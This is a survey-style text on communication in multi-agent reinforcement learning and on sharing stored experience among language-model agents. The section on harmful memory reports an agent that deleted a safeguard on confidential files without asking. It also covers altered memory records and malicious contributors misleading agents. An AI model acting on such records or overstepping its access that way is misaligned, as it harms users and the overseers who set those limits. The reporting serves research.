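When the second target appears, sensors 2 and 3 should scan it while sensor 1 rests, which earns 30 − 10 = 20. Otherwise, sensors 1 and 2 should scan area 1 and earn 20 − 10 = 10, so the average is 15. Without messages, sensor 1 must do the same thing in both cases. If it always scans, the team earns 15 or 10, an average of 12.5. If it never scans, the average is 10.

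QMIX got a reward of 12.5 per step, which is the best possible for agents that don't communicate, so a better mixing network could not have helped. A message can add 2.5 because it saves sensor 1 a wasted scan half the time.

With β = 0.001, NDQ learned to send only this message, from sensor 3 to sensor 1, and the team still performed optimally when Wang and colleagues cut 80% of messages. Suppose sensor 3 uses a mean of 4 for "target present" and 0 for "absent", so that the average penalty is 4β. Knowing whether to scan can lower the cross-entropy by at most ln 2, or about 0.69. The message is then easily worth sending when β = 0.001 and the penalty is 0.004, but not when β = 1 and the penalty is 4. The agents did stop sending messages with β = 1. With β = 0.00001, sensors 2 and 3 both reported the target to sensor 1, although one report was enough.

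In a second task, Hallway, two agents start at random positions in separate corridors, each four cells long. They win only if they step into a common goal cell at the same time. If one arrives first, the episode ends with no reward. QMIX lost about half its games. NDQ's agents learned to walk to the last cell before the goal, signal that they were ready, and enter together once both had signalled. They won every game, even with 80% of message entries cut.

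Wang and colleagues then tested NDQ on six StarCraft battles, with the units' sight range reduced from 9 to 2. In one, a flying Overseer knows where the enemies are, and two Roaches that start elsewhere have to find and kill them. In another, three Banelings must blow up at the same time, because a medical unit heals the enemy between attacks. NDQ did better than QMIX, especially in the most random battles, and clearly better than QMIX combined with TarMAC's attention-weighted messages.

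Cutting 80% of messages barely affected NDQ, while the TarMAC combination did much worse after losing the 80% of messages with the lowest attention weights. When Wang and colleagues cut every message, NDQ's win rate collapsed, so it depended on the remaining 20%. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because TarMAC's training included no penalty to concentrate information in a few messages. The savings are also hard to convert into bandwidth, because the paper counts each entry of a message as one bit, even though an entry can be a number such as 5.24.

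More recently, Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, add messages to VDN and QMIX and train the messages to help predict the agents' next observations. They justify this with a theorem that knowing past messages never increases uncertainty about the next observation. But the theorem holds for any message, including pure noise, which leaves the uncertainty unchanged. The method also rewards predicting details that don't affect any agent's choice, whereas NDQ ties a message to the receiver's action. Pina and colleagues nevertheless report better results than earlier methods, and good performance even with heavily compressed messages.

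### Messages that agents need only in training

Hallway can be solved without messages. If both agents count their steps, they can enter the goal on the fourth move, which gives each enough time to arrive from anywhere in the corridor. So QMIX's failure there doesn't prove that the agents lacked information.

The tutoring method that Wojtala and colleagues proposed uses this difference. It trains two sets of policies at once, and one set, the tutors, communicates. Each agent has a recurrent network that condenses everything it has observed and done into 64 numbers. A Transformer reads these summaries from all the agents and computes an adjustment to each one. Each agent then scores its actions using its adjusted summary, and QMIX combines the agents' scores. The adjustments start at zero, so the agents begin as ordinary QMIX agents and gradually come to rely on communication.

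The students have the same kind of network but receive nothing from their teammates. They learn to pick the action with their tutor's highest Q-value, without having to reproduce the values themselves. Only the students are needed after training.

Copying fails when the tutor's choice depends on something the student can't know. Wojtala and colleagues reduce this problem in two ways. First, the students choose a growing share of the actions during training, so the replay buffer fills with situations that students get into. Second, when the training procedure calculates the value of the next step, it uses the tutor's preferred action half the time and the student's the other half. The tutor therefore learns to avoid plans that would fail without communication.

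The table shows win rates in percent, with five runs per method. This version of Hallway has three agents, in corridors of 2, 6 and 10 cells.

| Task | QMIX | Tutors, with messages | Students, no messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 9.7 | 96.1 | 80.4 |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 and 6 | 56.2 | 85.6 | 90.5 |
| 6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots | 18.1 | 84.8 | 63.2 |
| 10 random Zerg units against 11 | 24.5 | 34.8 | 27.9 |

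In the battle with Stalkers, the students lost nothing by acting alone. In the Zerg battle from SMACv2, they kept only a third of the tutors' gain over QMIX. SMACv2 randomises each battle, so habits learned in training can't compensate as well for not knowing what a teammate sees. The Hydralisk result is less certain because the standard deviation across the students' runs was 32 points.

Wojtala and colleagues also ran 13 existing methods on Hallway without messages, and none solved it. The agents had to discover a common convention in a task that gives no reward until they all follow it, and messages made that convention easier to find. The agents weren't missing information, since the students later solved the task from their own observations. QMIX's monotonic limit wasn't the only obstacle either, since QPLEX, which doesn't have that limit, was among the methods that failed.

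### A mixer that knows who reached whom

In NDQ and tutoring, messages change the agents' values, but the mixing network gets no information about which messages arrived. That could matter over a real radio link, where walls weaken signals and simultaneous transmissions interfere. Suppose a predator finds the prey and broadcasts its position. The predator and a teammate can both plan around that position only if the message arrives. In *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu and Krishnamachari (2026) give the mixing network a record of which messages arrived.

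In their method, CLOVER, each agent scores every combination of an ordinary action and a choice to transmit or stay silent. A message sent in one step arrives in time for the next. During training, the mixer draws a graph with a link from j to i if i received j's message, and passes the agents' values along it:

z_i ← σ( W_i z_i + Σ_{j→i} ξ_ij z_j )

Each z_i starts as agent i's Q-value. A hypernetwork computes the weights W_i and ξ_ij from the global state and agent i's observation, and σ is a non-decreasing function. After one or more rounds, the mixer adds up the results and passes the sum through a final network to get Q_tot.

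CLOVER satisfies the individual-global-max (IGM) condition as QMIX does, by taking the absolute value of every weight. The condition also requires the graph to stay the same while agents compare their actions. It does, because the graph records messages from the previous step, so a decision to transmit now affects only the next graph.

For example, the mixer could calculate Q_1 + Q_2 when agent 2 has received agent 1's message and Q_2 alone when it hasn't. If Q_1 is 1 and Q_2 is 0, the joint value is 1 if the message arrived and 0 if it didn't. Hu and Krishnamachari use this example to prove that CLOVER can represent functions that an ordinary QMIX mixer can't. However, the proof assumes that QMIX's mixer has no record of which messages were delivered, and it doesn't compare CLOVER with the simpler option of adding that record to the state QMIX already uses.

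In the main test, four predators searched for a stationary prey on a 10×10 grid with a barrier. The table shows how many steps they needed after training, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Messages | Mixer uses deliveries | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOVER | Yes | Yes | 19.7 |
| CLOVER's agents with QMIX's mixer | Yes | No | 21.4 |
| QMIX | No | No | 25.0 |
| TarMAC with QMIX | Yes | No | 43.0 |

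Hu and Krishnamachari report 19.7 steps for CLOVER and 25.0 for QMIX, their best baseline. The two methods differ in more than their mixers, because QMIX's agents send no messages. Replacing only the mixer changes the result by 1.7 steps, so most of the 5.3-step gap doesn't come from the mixer. Even those 1.7 steps may have another cause, since CLOVER's mixer also treats agents as interchangeable and QMIX's doesn't.

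On a smaller grid with three predators, all the methods with messages ended at about 13 steps. In Lumberjacks, where at least two agents must stand next to a tree to fell it, the graph-based mixer raised the average return from −10.1 to −8.6 on the larger map.

How a receiver combines messages may matter as much as the mixer. Earlier predator tests without the new mixer took 18.7 steps when the receiver passed each message through a network and added up the results, and 21.2 steps when it averaged the messages first.

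Wojtala and colleagues provide some evidence that a mixer can work without delivery records. They cut links between their communicating tutors at random, for several steps at a time, and did not tell the agents or the mixer which links were down. The tutors still performed well in StarCraft with up to 60% of links broken. However, failures on a shared radio channel depend on where the agents are and how often they transmit, and the simulated failures did not.

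### QMIX as a way of choosing links

Teams of language models face a different choice. They can already write to one another, but every message adds tokens for someone to generate and read. In *Agent Q-Mix*, which appeared in April 2026, QMIX decides who sends text to whom. The language models themselves don't change. A small network scores six communication actions for each of three agents at the start of every round:

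- work alone and send nothing;
- broadcast to all the others;
- send a query to one other agent;
- collect the answers of all the others;
- pass the result to the next agent for checking;
- debate with one partner, with messages in both directions.

The three choices together determine the graph for that round. All the agents hear each other if every agent broadcasts, and no agent hears another if they all work alone. The teams use three rounds for mathematics and two for coding and reasoning. Another language-model call then combines the agents' outputs into a final answer.

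The team's reward is

R = w_acc × accuracy − w_tok × min(tokens / 10,000, 1)

On the open model GPT-OSS-120B, w_acc was 1.25 and w_tok was 0.10. A correct answer that takes 4,000 tokens therefore scores 1.25 − 0.04 = 1.21, and one that takes 10,000 scores 1.15. Using the extra 6,000 tokens raises the expected score if it makes a correct answer more likely by over 4.8 percentage points. Tokens beyond 10,000 carry no further penalty.

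The trained teams mostly broadcast on mathematics problems and often worked alone on coding problems that the base model could already solve. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, they mixed queries and debates. The paper is less clear about how the links change between rounds. It says teams typically start with few links and add more, but also calls the opposite order typical of hard mathematics.

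With GPT-OSS-120B as the base model, Agent Q-Mix averaged 72.7% accuracy across seven tests. Microsoft's AutoGen, a framework for building teams of language models, averaged 68.6%, and a single model answering directly averaged 48.7%. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Agent Q-Mix's lead over the best alternative was smaller, 66.9% to 64.9%.

The average gives each test equal weight, although three of them have only 30 questions. The table converts the scores of the two leading methods on GPT-OSS-120B into numbers of correct answers.

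| Test | Questions | AutoGen | Agent Q-Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 156 | 160 |
| MMLU-Pro | 70 | 57 | 65 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 16 | 19 |
| AIME 2026 | 30 | 21 | 18 |
| HMMT 2025 | 30 | 13 | 16 |
| Beyond-AIME | 100 | 37 | 42 |

The 4.1-point lead comes from 20 extra correct answers out of 824. On a 30-question test, three answers change the score by 10 points, and chance alone could easily produce that. The scores are medians of three runs, which reduces the noise from randomness in the models' answers but not from the small number of questions.

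Training used just 15 examples for each of the three subjects. That may be enough for a network that only chooses among six actions, and results changed little with 50 or 100 examples. But it gives the network little chance to learn which kinds of problem need which links. The MMLU-Pro training and test questions came from the same split of the data, so they may overlap. An overlap would matter less than usual because the network learns about links, not answers.

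The paper also replaced one of the three agents with one that deliberately gave wrong answers. On 70 MMLU-Pro questions, Agent Q-Mix lost 2.86 points (two answers) and AutoGen lost 10 (seven answers). The paper reports that the other agents received fewer messages from the faulty one and exchanged more among themselves, which would explain the result. However, a difference of five answers on one test is weak evidence of general robustness.

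None of this shows that value decomposition was necessary. Three agents with six actions each have 216 joint actions per round, few enough for a central learner to score directly. The paper's ablations vary the number of agents, training examples, rounds and reward weights, but none replaces the QMIX mixer. The network that scores an agent's actions also reads the observations of the agents linked to that agent, so agents don't choose from local information alone.

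In October 2026, Li, Yu and colleagues reran Agent Q-Mix as a baseline for their method, ACTS, in *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026). Average accuracy on nine tests with GPT-OSS-120B was 57.8% for direct answers, 71.8% for Agent Q-Mix and 75.0% for ACTS. Agent Q-Mix again beat the other existing methods on average, but on some tests its advantage over a single model was very different from the one originally reported. The table shows accuracy in percent on the four mathematics tests.

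| Test | Direct, original | Agent Q-Mix, original | Direct, rerun | Agent Q-Mix, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 23.3 | 63.3 | 60.0 | 80.0 |
| AIME 2026 | 20.0 | 60.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| HMMT 2025 | 26.7 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 66.7 |
| Beyond-AIME | 18.0 | 42.0 | 16.0 | 36.0 |

In the rerun, Agent Q-Mix's gain on AIME 2026 shrank from 40 points to 3.3, which is a single question. Both papers used the same base model, so the settings for the direct answers probably differed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, Agent Q-Mix scored 38.4% in the rerun, below the single model's 42.4%. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the base model, Agent Q-Mix was only 0.2 points ahead of a method that generates the whole graph centrally.

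In Agent Q-Mix, agents choose a type of communication, and fixed rules turn that choice into links. In ACTS, an agent can also use attention to select its partners, based on their roles and what has happened so far. ACTS also changes the mixer, giving each agent's value a non-negative weight that depends on whom the agent is linked to, much as in CLOVER. On GPT-OSS-120B, ACTS used 15% fewer tokens than Agent Q-Mix and scored 3.2 points higher. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it used 14% fewer and scored 6.2 points higher.

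### Missing facts and missing coordination

In the sensor task, the right action for sensor 1 depends on a fact that only its teammates can observe. Only messages can solve this problem, whichever mixer is used. The monotonic limit is a separate problem. In the three-action game, both agents earn 8 if they choose A together and lose 12 if only one chooses it. Both already know the full state, so neither learns anything new from a message about what the other has observed.

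NDQ and CLOVER don't remove this limit. Their messages summarise the sender's history up to, but not including, its current action, and CLOVER's mixer is still monotonic for every possible delivery record. A message would help in the three-action game only if it revealed the sender's choice before the receiver chose.

Suppose agent 1 announces its action first. Even VDN's plain sum can then fit all nine payoffs. Agent 1 values A at 8 and the other two actions at 0. Agent 2's values depend on the announcement:

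| Agent 1 announces | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −20 | −20 |
| B or C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

If agent 1 announces A and agent 2 chooses B, for example, the sum is 8 − 20 = −12, which is correct. Both agents now choose A.

But an exact fit no longer guarantees the right choice. Adding 10 to agent 1's value for B and subtracting 10 from all of agent 2's values after it hears B leaves every sum the same, yet agent 1 now prefers B, and the team earns 0. The usual proof of IGM assumes that one agent's action doesn't change another agent's values within the same step, but an announcement does change them. One solution is to require agent 2's best value to be 0 after every announcement, so that agent 1's values reflect the whole team's result. The agents also have to choose in turn, which takes extra time at every step.

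Hallway has the same structure when agents are about to enter the goal, since each should step in only if the others do. With NDQ's "ready" signal, each agent knows what the other will do next and can rank its actions accordingly. Agents can also coordinate through a shared step count, without a channel, if they learn the convention during training.

A designer can tell which problem a team has by letting every agent observe the full state in a simulator. If QMIX still fails, missing observations can't be the only cause, and the team may need announcements or a less restrictive method. If it succeeds, the extra information helps, but the agents may need it only while they learn. The designer can then estimate how much performance the team would lose without a channel during the task by training students that receive no messages, as Wojtala and colleagues did.

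## How do language-model agents learn from each other's experience?

Most of the agents described so far had to change their Q-tables or network weights to learn from a teammate. A language-model agent can instead read a written record of what another agent did and act on it without retraining. The two agents can be different models from different companies, and they don't need the importance weights that SEAC uses to correct for a partner's different policy.

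A record helps an agent only while it is in the agent's prompt, and each one adds tokens to read, so the agent needs to find the right record for each task. Most systems therefore keep records in a searchable store. They turn each record into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and retrieve the records whose embeddings are closest to that of the current problem.

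### Trajectories or lessons

A record of an agent's experience can be a whole trajectory or a short lesson drawn from one or more trajectories. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a general shift from storing raw trajectories to correcting them, and then to extracting rules from many of them. A rule is shorter and easier to reuse than a trajectory, but whoever writes it has to judge which details matter.

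In *Agent KB*, Tang, Qin and colleagues (2025) found an advantage for lessons. They used a language model to turn logs from about 7,500 research and question-answering tasks into structured records that agents built on different software could share. After an agent attempts a new question, one helper looks up records relevant to the overall plan, and another looks up records that match apparent mistakes in the attempt. The agent then tries again with their advice.

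GAIA tests general assistants on questions that involve web searches and other tools. On 165 of these questions, GPT-4.1 answered 91 correctly alone, 101 with Agent KB, and 96 with raw logs in place of Agent KB's lessons. But GPT-4.1 alone had only one attempt, while the agent using Agent KB had two. When both could retry the questions they had failed, GPT-4.1 answered 111 correctly with Agent KB and 102 without it. In a test of repairing software, Agent KB raised the success rates of five models by 2 to 9 percentage points.

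In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) found the opposite for agents that reused their own experience. Across three models and three tasks, agents succeeded on average 53.5% of the time when they stored trajectories, 49.0% when they stored lessons, and 49.3% when they stored both. The best method, which succeeded 59.9% of the time, stored only trajectories. It used them directly or wrote a new lesson from them for each task, which it then discarded.

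The two results are compatible if a lesson's usefulness depends on adapting it to the task at hand. Without the step that adapts lessons, Agent KB did no better than GPT-4.1 alone.

Failed attempts can serve as warnings. But when Wang and colleagues made agents use the same kind of lesson every time, the kind that worked best in both tasks they compared came from successful attempts.

A system also has to decide which records to trust. It can judge a record by the contributor's general ability, by how tasks turned out after agents read the record, or by how many attempts support it.

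### A store for dozens of different models

In *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, Kim, He and colleagues (2026) tested sharing experience in a large, mixed population of agents. Their system, MATM, is named after the psychologist Daniel Wegner's term for groups whose members remember different things and know where to find the rest.

MATM stores only successful trajectories, in short overlapping pieces. Each piece has two parts:

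- the search key, made from the task description, the previous five steps and the current observation;
- the content, which is the action taken at that point and the steps that followed, five in all.

Suppose an agent has to put a clean apple on a table and has just picked one up. It searches for records of agents in a similar situation and reads what they did next, such as washing the apple at the sink. If it searched by task description alone, it might get instructions for finding an apple, which it has already done. At each step, a separate call to a language model decides whether the agent needs a new record, and the agent reads only one record at a time.

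The most similar record isn't always the most useful, so Kim and colleagues measured how much records helped. An agent first attempted a training task without any records. They then picked a random point in that attempt and had the agent continue from it five times, each time with a different one of the 20 most similar records. A record scored +1 if it turned a failure into a success, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 if the outcome stayed the same. They trained a ranking model to predict these scores from 44 features, including the similarity of the situations, the identity of the agent reading the record, and the contributing agent's results on 11 public benchmarks. SUPER's selection rule uses only the sender's prediction error.

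The tests used ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites such as shops and forums. Thirty-five models contributed records for ALFWorld and 37 for WebArena. The same 34 models, ranging from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, used the records in both. The store contained no solutions to the test tasks, but it covered similar rooms and the same websites. The table shows averages over five runs.

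| Choice of record | ALFWorld success | ALFWorld steps | WebArena success | WebArena steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No records | 47.1% | 11.8 | 18.2% | 22.0 |
| Most similar | 55.1% | 11.2 | 20.5% | 20.3 |
| Ranked by a small neural network | 58.6% | 11.0 | 20.5% | 19.9 |
| Ranked by LambdaMART | 57.2% | 10.8 | 18.2% | 20.4 |
| Ranked by SVMRank | 64.3% | 10.3 | 20.5% | 20.3 |

On ALFWorld, ranking by predicted benefit produced more than twice the gain of ranking by similarity alone. On WebArena, the total improvement was two tasks out of 88. The ranking models had only 290 scored examples to learn from on WebArena, compared with 3,550 on ALFWorld.

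Another test suggests that web tasks also depend more on exact details. Kim and colleagues gave one model, GPT-OSS 20B, access to records of the same task in the same environment. On WebArena, its success rate was 16.6% with no records, 20.0% with the usual store and 40.4% with the same-task records. On ALFWorld, the usual store already provided most of the improvement, with rates of 20.1%, 34.3% and 38.7% respectively.

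Records from stronger models were not clearly more useful than records from weaker ones. Kim and colleagues compared the reader's gain in each contributor-reader pair with the difference in general ability between the two models, and found correlations of 0.03 to 0.09, none statistically significant. In many pairs, the reader gained nothing. On ALFWorld, the reader did better in 51% of pairs when it got the most similar record, and in 61% when SVMRank chose the record. These figures are rough because each reader attempted only about eight ALFWorld tasks per run.

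Findings differ on which models benefit most from shared experience. *LifeMem* (2026) reports larger gains for weaker models, while Tang and colleagues conclude that more capable models make better use of shared lessons.

Agents generally succeeded more often when they had a larger store of records to draw on. When Kim and colleagues increased the ALFWorld store from 10% of its records to all of them, success rose at every stage. On WebArena, success dipped with half the records but was highest with the full store. Variety among contributors also seems to matter. Three contributors had supplied 98.6% of the ALFWorld records, but nearly a third of the records that agents read came from the other 31 contributors.

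Using records also reduced the total number of tokens used per solved task. In separate ALFWorld tests, the reduction was 34% for GPT-OSS 20B and 28% for Qwen3-32B, although the added text made the average attempt's input slightly longer.

### Combining an agent's own evidence with others'

MATM's ranking model stays fixed after training, so it doesn't learn from how useful a record proves to each reader. *XferAgent* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does. Each agent has a private collection of lessons and adds simplified versions to a shared one, leaving out the original question, the answer and the full trajectory. Every lesson is labeled "success" or "failure".

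Agents with different tools often describe the same lesson in different words, so XferAgent tries to merge duplicates. It compares each new lesson with existing ones that have the same label, looking for an embedding similarity above a threshold. If it finds no match, it adds the new lesson, and if it finds one, it merges the two. If it finds several, it merges the new lesson with the closest match only if that match's similarity is higher than the next by a set margin. For example, if the threshold were 0.92 and the margin 0.03, a new lesson with similarities of 0.96 and 0.94 to two existing ones would stay separate, because it isn't clear which one it repeats.

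After a merge, the system still keeps each agent's results separately. It can therefore give an agent a score that combines its own evidence with everyone else's:

score = (z + κp) / (n + κ)

Here n is the number of times the agent has used the lesson, z is the number of those uses in which the task succeeded, and p is the lesson's score among other agents. The weight κ sets how many uses the other agents' evidence counts as.

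Suppose p is 0.8 and κ is 4. Before the agent has tried the lesson, its score is 0.8. After one success in two uses, the score is (1 + 3.2)/(2 + 4) = 0.70, still close to p. After eight successes in 20 uses, it is (8 + 3.2)/(20 + 4) = 0.47, close to the agent's own success rate of 0.40. A lesson that works well for most agents can therefore end up with a low score for an agent that has different tools. In the ALFWorld tests, κ was 2, and a lesson that no agent had used started at 0.50.

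The formula has a credit assignment problem, though, because it gives every lesson in the prompt the same credit for the result. On ALFWorld, a prompt can contain up to ten lessons. A useless lesson that happens to accompany easy tasks will get a high score.

XferAgent ranks lessons by this score and their similarity to the task. It also follows links between related lessons, so it can find relevant ones whose wording doesn't resemble the task description. The table shows how many tasks agents solved.

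| | GAIA, Qwen3-Next-80B | GAIA, GPT-5.6 Luna | ALFWorld | MBPP (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 301 | 301 | 274 | 60 |
| No memory | 83 | 145 | 232 | 30 |
| Agent KB, adapted | 87 | 140 | 242 | 30 |
| XferAgent | 89 | 157 | 243 | 32 |

XferAgent came first each time, but often by very little, and such results can vary by chance. In a further experiment on 45 GAIA questions, Li and colleagues changed two settings that turned out to have no effect on which lessons the agents read, yet the number of correct answers ranged from 21 to 26. Similar variation could account for a good part of the 12-question gain with GPT-5.6 Luna.

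With that model, agents that used only shared lessons solved 153 GAIA tasks, and agents that used only their own solved 141. Li and colleagues write that agents' own experience contributed more, but these results suggest that shared lessons did. Without the outcome scores, the full system solved 145 tasks, the same number as with no memory.

Li and colleagues also varied the number of contributing agents, half of which ran on a different software framework. Average accuracy on 60 GAIA questions was 40.4% with two contributors, 47.2% with four and 55.0% with eight. Each contributor added experience from 20 questions, so the gain may come from the extra experience and not from having more agents.

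### When others' experience adds something

An agent that has already done many similar tasks may have little to learn from others. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* with agents that each served a different user. Their system, ShareMem, shares procedures but keeps personal preferences private. For example, a shared record might include the step of checking the user's seating preference before booking, and the agent then looks up that preference in its own user's memory.

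Hu and colleagues ran their main test on Mind2Web, a set of recorded tasks on real websites, using agents that had no experience of their own with the test sites. Sharing raised the proportion of correct steps by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points for four models, compared with agents that used only their own memory. They then redistributed the same training tasks among users so that agents had more experience of their own with the test sites.

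| Test tasks on sites the agent already knew | Gain from sharing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.10 |
| 50% | 1.30 |
| 99% | −0.13 |

The quality of the source also mattered. These records came from human demonstrations, and when Hu and colleagues replaced them with agents' own attempts at the same tasks, the score fell by 5.9 points with sharing and by 1.5 points without it. The 4.4-point gap between those drops is about as large as the 4.1-point advantage in the main test. Accepting only the best attempts isn't a complete solution, because it leaves agents with few records to learn from.

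Sharing preferences caused a different problem, because agents sometimes applied other users' preferences to the current user. This happened in a version where agents could also read other users' preferences, even though these were labeled with whose they were and agents were told not to treat them as the current user's. On MemoryCode, where agents have to follow a user's coding rules over many sessions, this version scored 50.1 out of 100 with the Gemma model, compared with 57.6 for ShareMem and 56.9 for agents that had only their own user's preferences. This version reserved seven of the ten places in the search results for the current user, who would otherwise have had fewer than two on average.

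### Taking lessons to a new environment

Lessons from one environment can include details that are wrong in another. If a robot learns to heat water in one kitchen, "fill the kettle before heating it" is useful to a robot in another kitchen, but the kettle's location may be different there. *MemCo* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps the details in each agent's local memory and shares only general procedures, replacing the names of specific things with words such as "object" and "tool". It does this conversion with rules written for each benchmark, so a new kind of task would need new rules.

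A procedure enters the shared memory only if enough attempts support it. Each attempt counts as one vote for or against, and MemCo calculates a cautious estimate of the success rate, known as the Wilson lower bound:

W = [ n₊ + z²/2 − z √(n₊n₋/n + z²/4) ] / (n + z²)

Here n₊ and n₋ are the votes for and against, n is their total, and z is 1.645, which corresponds to 95% confidence. MemCo shares a procedure if W is at least 0.35.

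| For | Against | Success rate | W | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.27 | No |
| 2 | 0 | 100% | 0.43 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | 60% | 0.27 | No |
| 30 | 20 | 60% | 0.48 | Yes |

Compared with the plain success rate at the same threshold, this rule cut the shared memory from 736 records to 426 and raised success on ALFWorld by 2.3 percentage points in familiar room layouts and 1.4 points in new ones.

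Before each action, the memory system MemCo selects records that fit the current state, the stage of the task and the goal. In new layouts, Qwen3-32B succeeded in 97.5% of tasks with MemCo, compared with 87.2% with the best rival memory system and 79.7% without persistent memory. The smaller Qwen3-4B succeeded in 82.8% with MemCo, 57.7% with the best rival and 46.3% without persistent memory. Liao and colleagues report MemCo's lead over the best rival on the smaller model as 43%, a relative gain equal to 25 percentage points. With GPT-4o-mini, MemCo reached 50.0% and the best rival 49.3%.

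The shared procedures provided most of the benefit in new layouts. Qwen3-32B completed 89.6% of the tasks in these layouts with only local memory, 97.1% with only shared memory and 97.9% with both.

### When stored experience does harm

In several of these comparisons, some memory systems made agents perform worse. When Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna on GAIA, all five rival memory systems led to fewer correct answers than using no memory, by between 2 and 19 out of 301 questions. Liao and colleagues found that G-Memory, which pools experience, lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on planning puzzles from 76.3% to 68.5%. A-Mem, which doesn't share experience between agents, lowered it to 54.6%, so pooling can't be the only cause. A system that helps overall can still introduce errors. Agent KB corrected 25 of GPT-4.1's wrong answers on GAIA but introduced 15 new ones.

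Irrelevant records are one reason agents can do worse when they use stored experience. *LifeMem* describes agents whose performance fell because a cluttered store returned trajectories unrelated to the task. When Liao and colleagues replaced MemCo's usual selection of records in the prompt with a fixed set of five local and five shared records, success on ALFWorld fell by 10.7 points in familiar layouts and 16.1 points in new ones.

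Wrong records can do more damage, because agents tend to believe them. In *MemDoctor* (2026), researchers altered facts in an agent's memory. The failure rate was 43 percentage points higher than after harmless edits, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the altered record. A model asked to find the fault without feedback on the answer noticed nothing wrong in two thirds of cases. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an agent in a building game whose notes contained the false belief that it had to throw its towers rather than place them. When researchers erased that belief, the agent built significantly taller towers.

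Even an accurate note can mislead an agent in a different situation. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), an agent had a note from an earlier task in which it had deleted a scratch file. In a new task, it deleted a step that restricted access to confidential files, and it didn't ask first. It acted unsafely in all ten runs with the note.

A wrong lesson can also keep causing mistakes after it is deleted. As Wang and colleagues explain, an agent that follows the lesson produces a trajectory containing the same mistake. If a system later draws lessons from that trajectory, the mistake can return as a new rule. They compared agents that stored their lessons with agents that discarded each lesson after one task. The table shows success rates in percent.

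| Model and task | Lessons stored | Lessons discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 26.7 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, online shopping | 34.0 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 92.7 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shopping | 47.3 | 54.0 |

Discarding lessons was better in all four cases. Wang and colleagues also found that lessons associated with poor results tended to be followed by others like them, although this doesn't prove that the earlier lessons caused the later ones.

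The experiments with altered facts, false beliefs, misapplied notes and discarded lessons all tested agents that read their own memory. A shared store could spread the same mistakes to other agents. Unlike an error in a live conversation, a stored error can reach agents that start work months later.

The checks in current systems would catch only some of these errors. MATM accepts any successful trajectory, even one with a harmful step, and Kim and colleagues note that MATM has no defence against malicious contributors. MemCo can share a procedure after two successful attempts, both of which may come from the same agent. XferAgent lowers a lesson's score when tasks fail, but it also favours lessons that several agents have contributed. If a second agent reads a wrong lesson, succeeds anyway and records the lesson again, XferAgent could count this as independent support.

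XferAgent records which shared lessons an agent had read when it produced a new one. A designer could use those links to find everything that came from a faulty lesson, or to avoid counting repeated lessons as new evidence. Wang and colleagues propose discarding lessons after use. This removes a faulty lesson but not the trajectories it produced, so a later lesson can still repeat the mistake.

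## How can one tell whether agents use the messages they receive?

When a team scores higher with a communication channel than without one, the content of its messages may explain little of the gain. A channel usually adds parts to the agents' networks, and a larger network can score higher even if the agents ignore the messages. The channel can also add computation, as when agents with Agent KB had a second attempt at each question. Even a message with no relevant content can improve an agent's behaviour, perhaps by prompting a language model to write its answers in the format that a test requires.

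*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) measured some of these effects in C2C, a system in which one language model passes its internal state to another. The table gives the receiver's average accuracy on four question-answering tests.

| Receiver | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% |
| Alone, after further training | 41.5% |
| With the state of a copy of itself | 46.4% |
| With the state of a different model | 48.0% |

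The full system gained 11 percentage points over the receiver alone. But the receiver gained 9.5 points even when paired with a copy of itself, which contained no extra knowledge. Fu and colleagues conclude that the improvement doesn't come only from added capacity. The last row supports them, but using a different model as the partner accounts for only 1.5 of the 11 points.

### Signalling and listening

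Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguished two conditions for communication. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does. Positive listening means that a message changes what the receiver does, compared with an empty message. A robot that sends a 1 whenever it sees an exit is signalling, even if its partner's radio is off. Positive listening is also easy to satisfy, since a robot that slows down after every message would qualify. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening a relatively weak demand and adds a stricter version.

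Lowe and colleagues found signalling without listening in a simple game. In each round, two agents saw a new pair of payoff tables, one for each agent. They exchanged messages and then chose their actions at the same time. The table below shows how much an agent's message revealed about its own next action, measured as mutual information. Zero means the message revealed nothing.

| | 2×2 payoffs | 4×4 payoffs | 8×8 payoffs |
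|---|---|---|---|
| Random messages | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| Normal training | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Receivers get random replacements | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Agents trained normally seemed to announce their intentions, but they did so just as much when the experimenters replaced every message with a random one before it arrived. The announcements therefore couldn't have developed because they were useful. They were a side effect of the network's design, in which each agent used the same internal layers to choose its message and its action. Those layers had learned to sort situations by the best action, so the messages reflected that sorting too. When the agents used separate networks for messages and actions, most of the effect disappeared.

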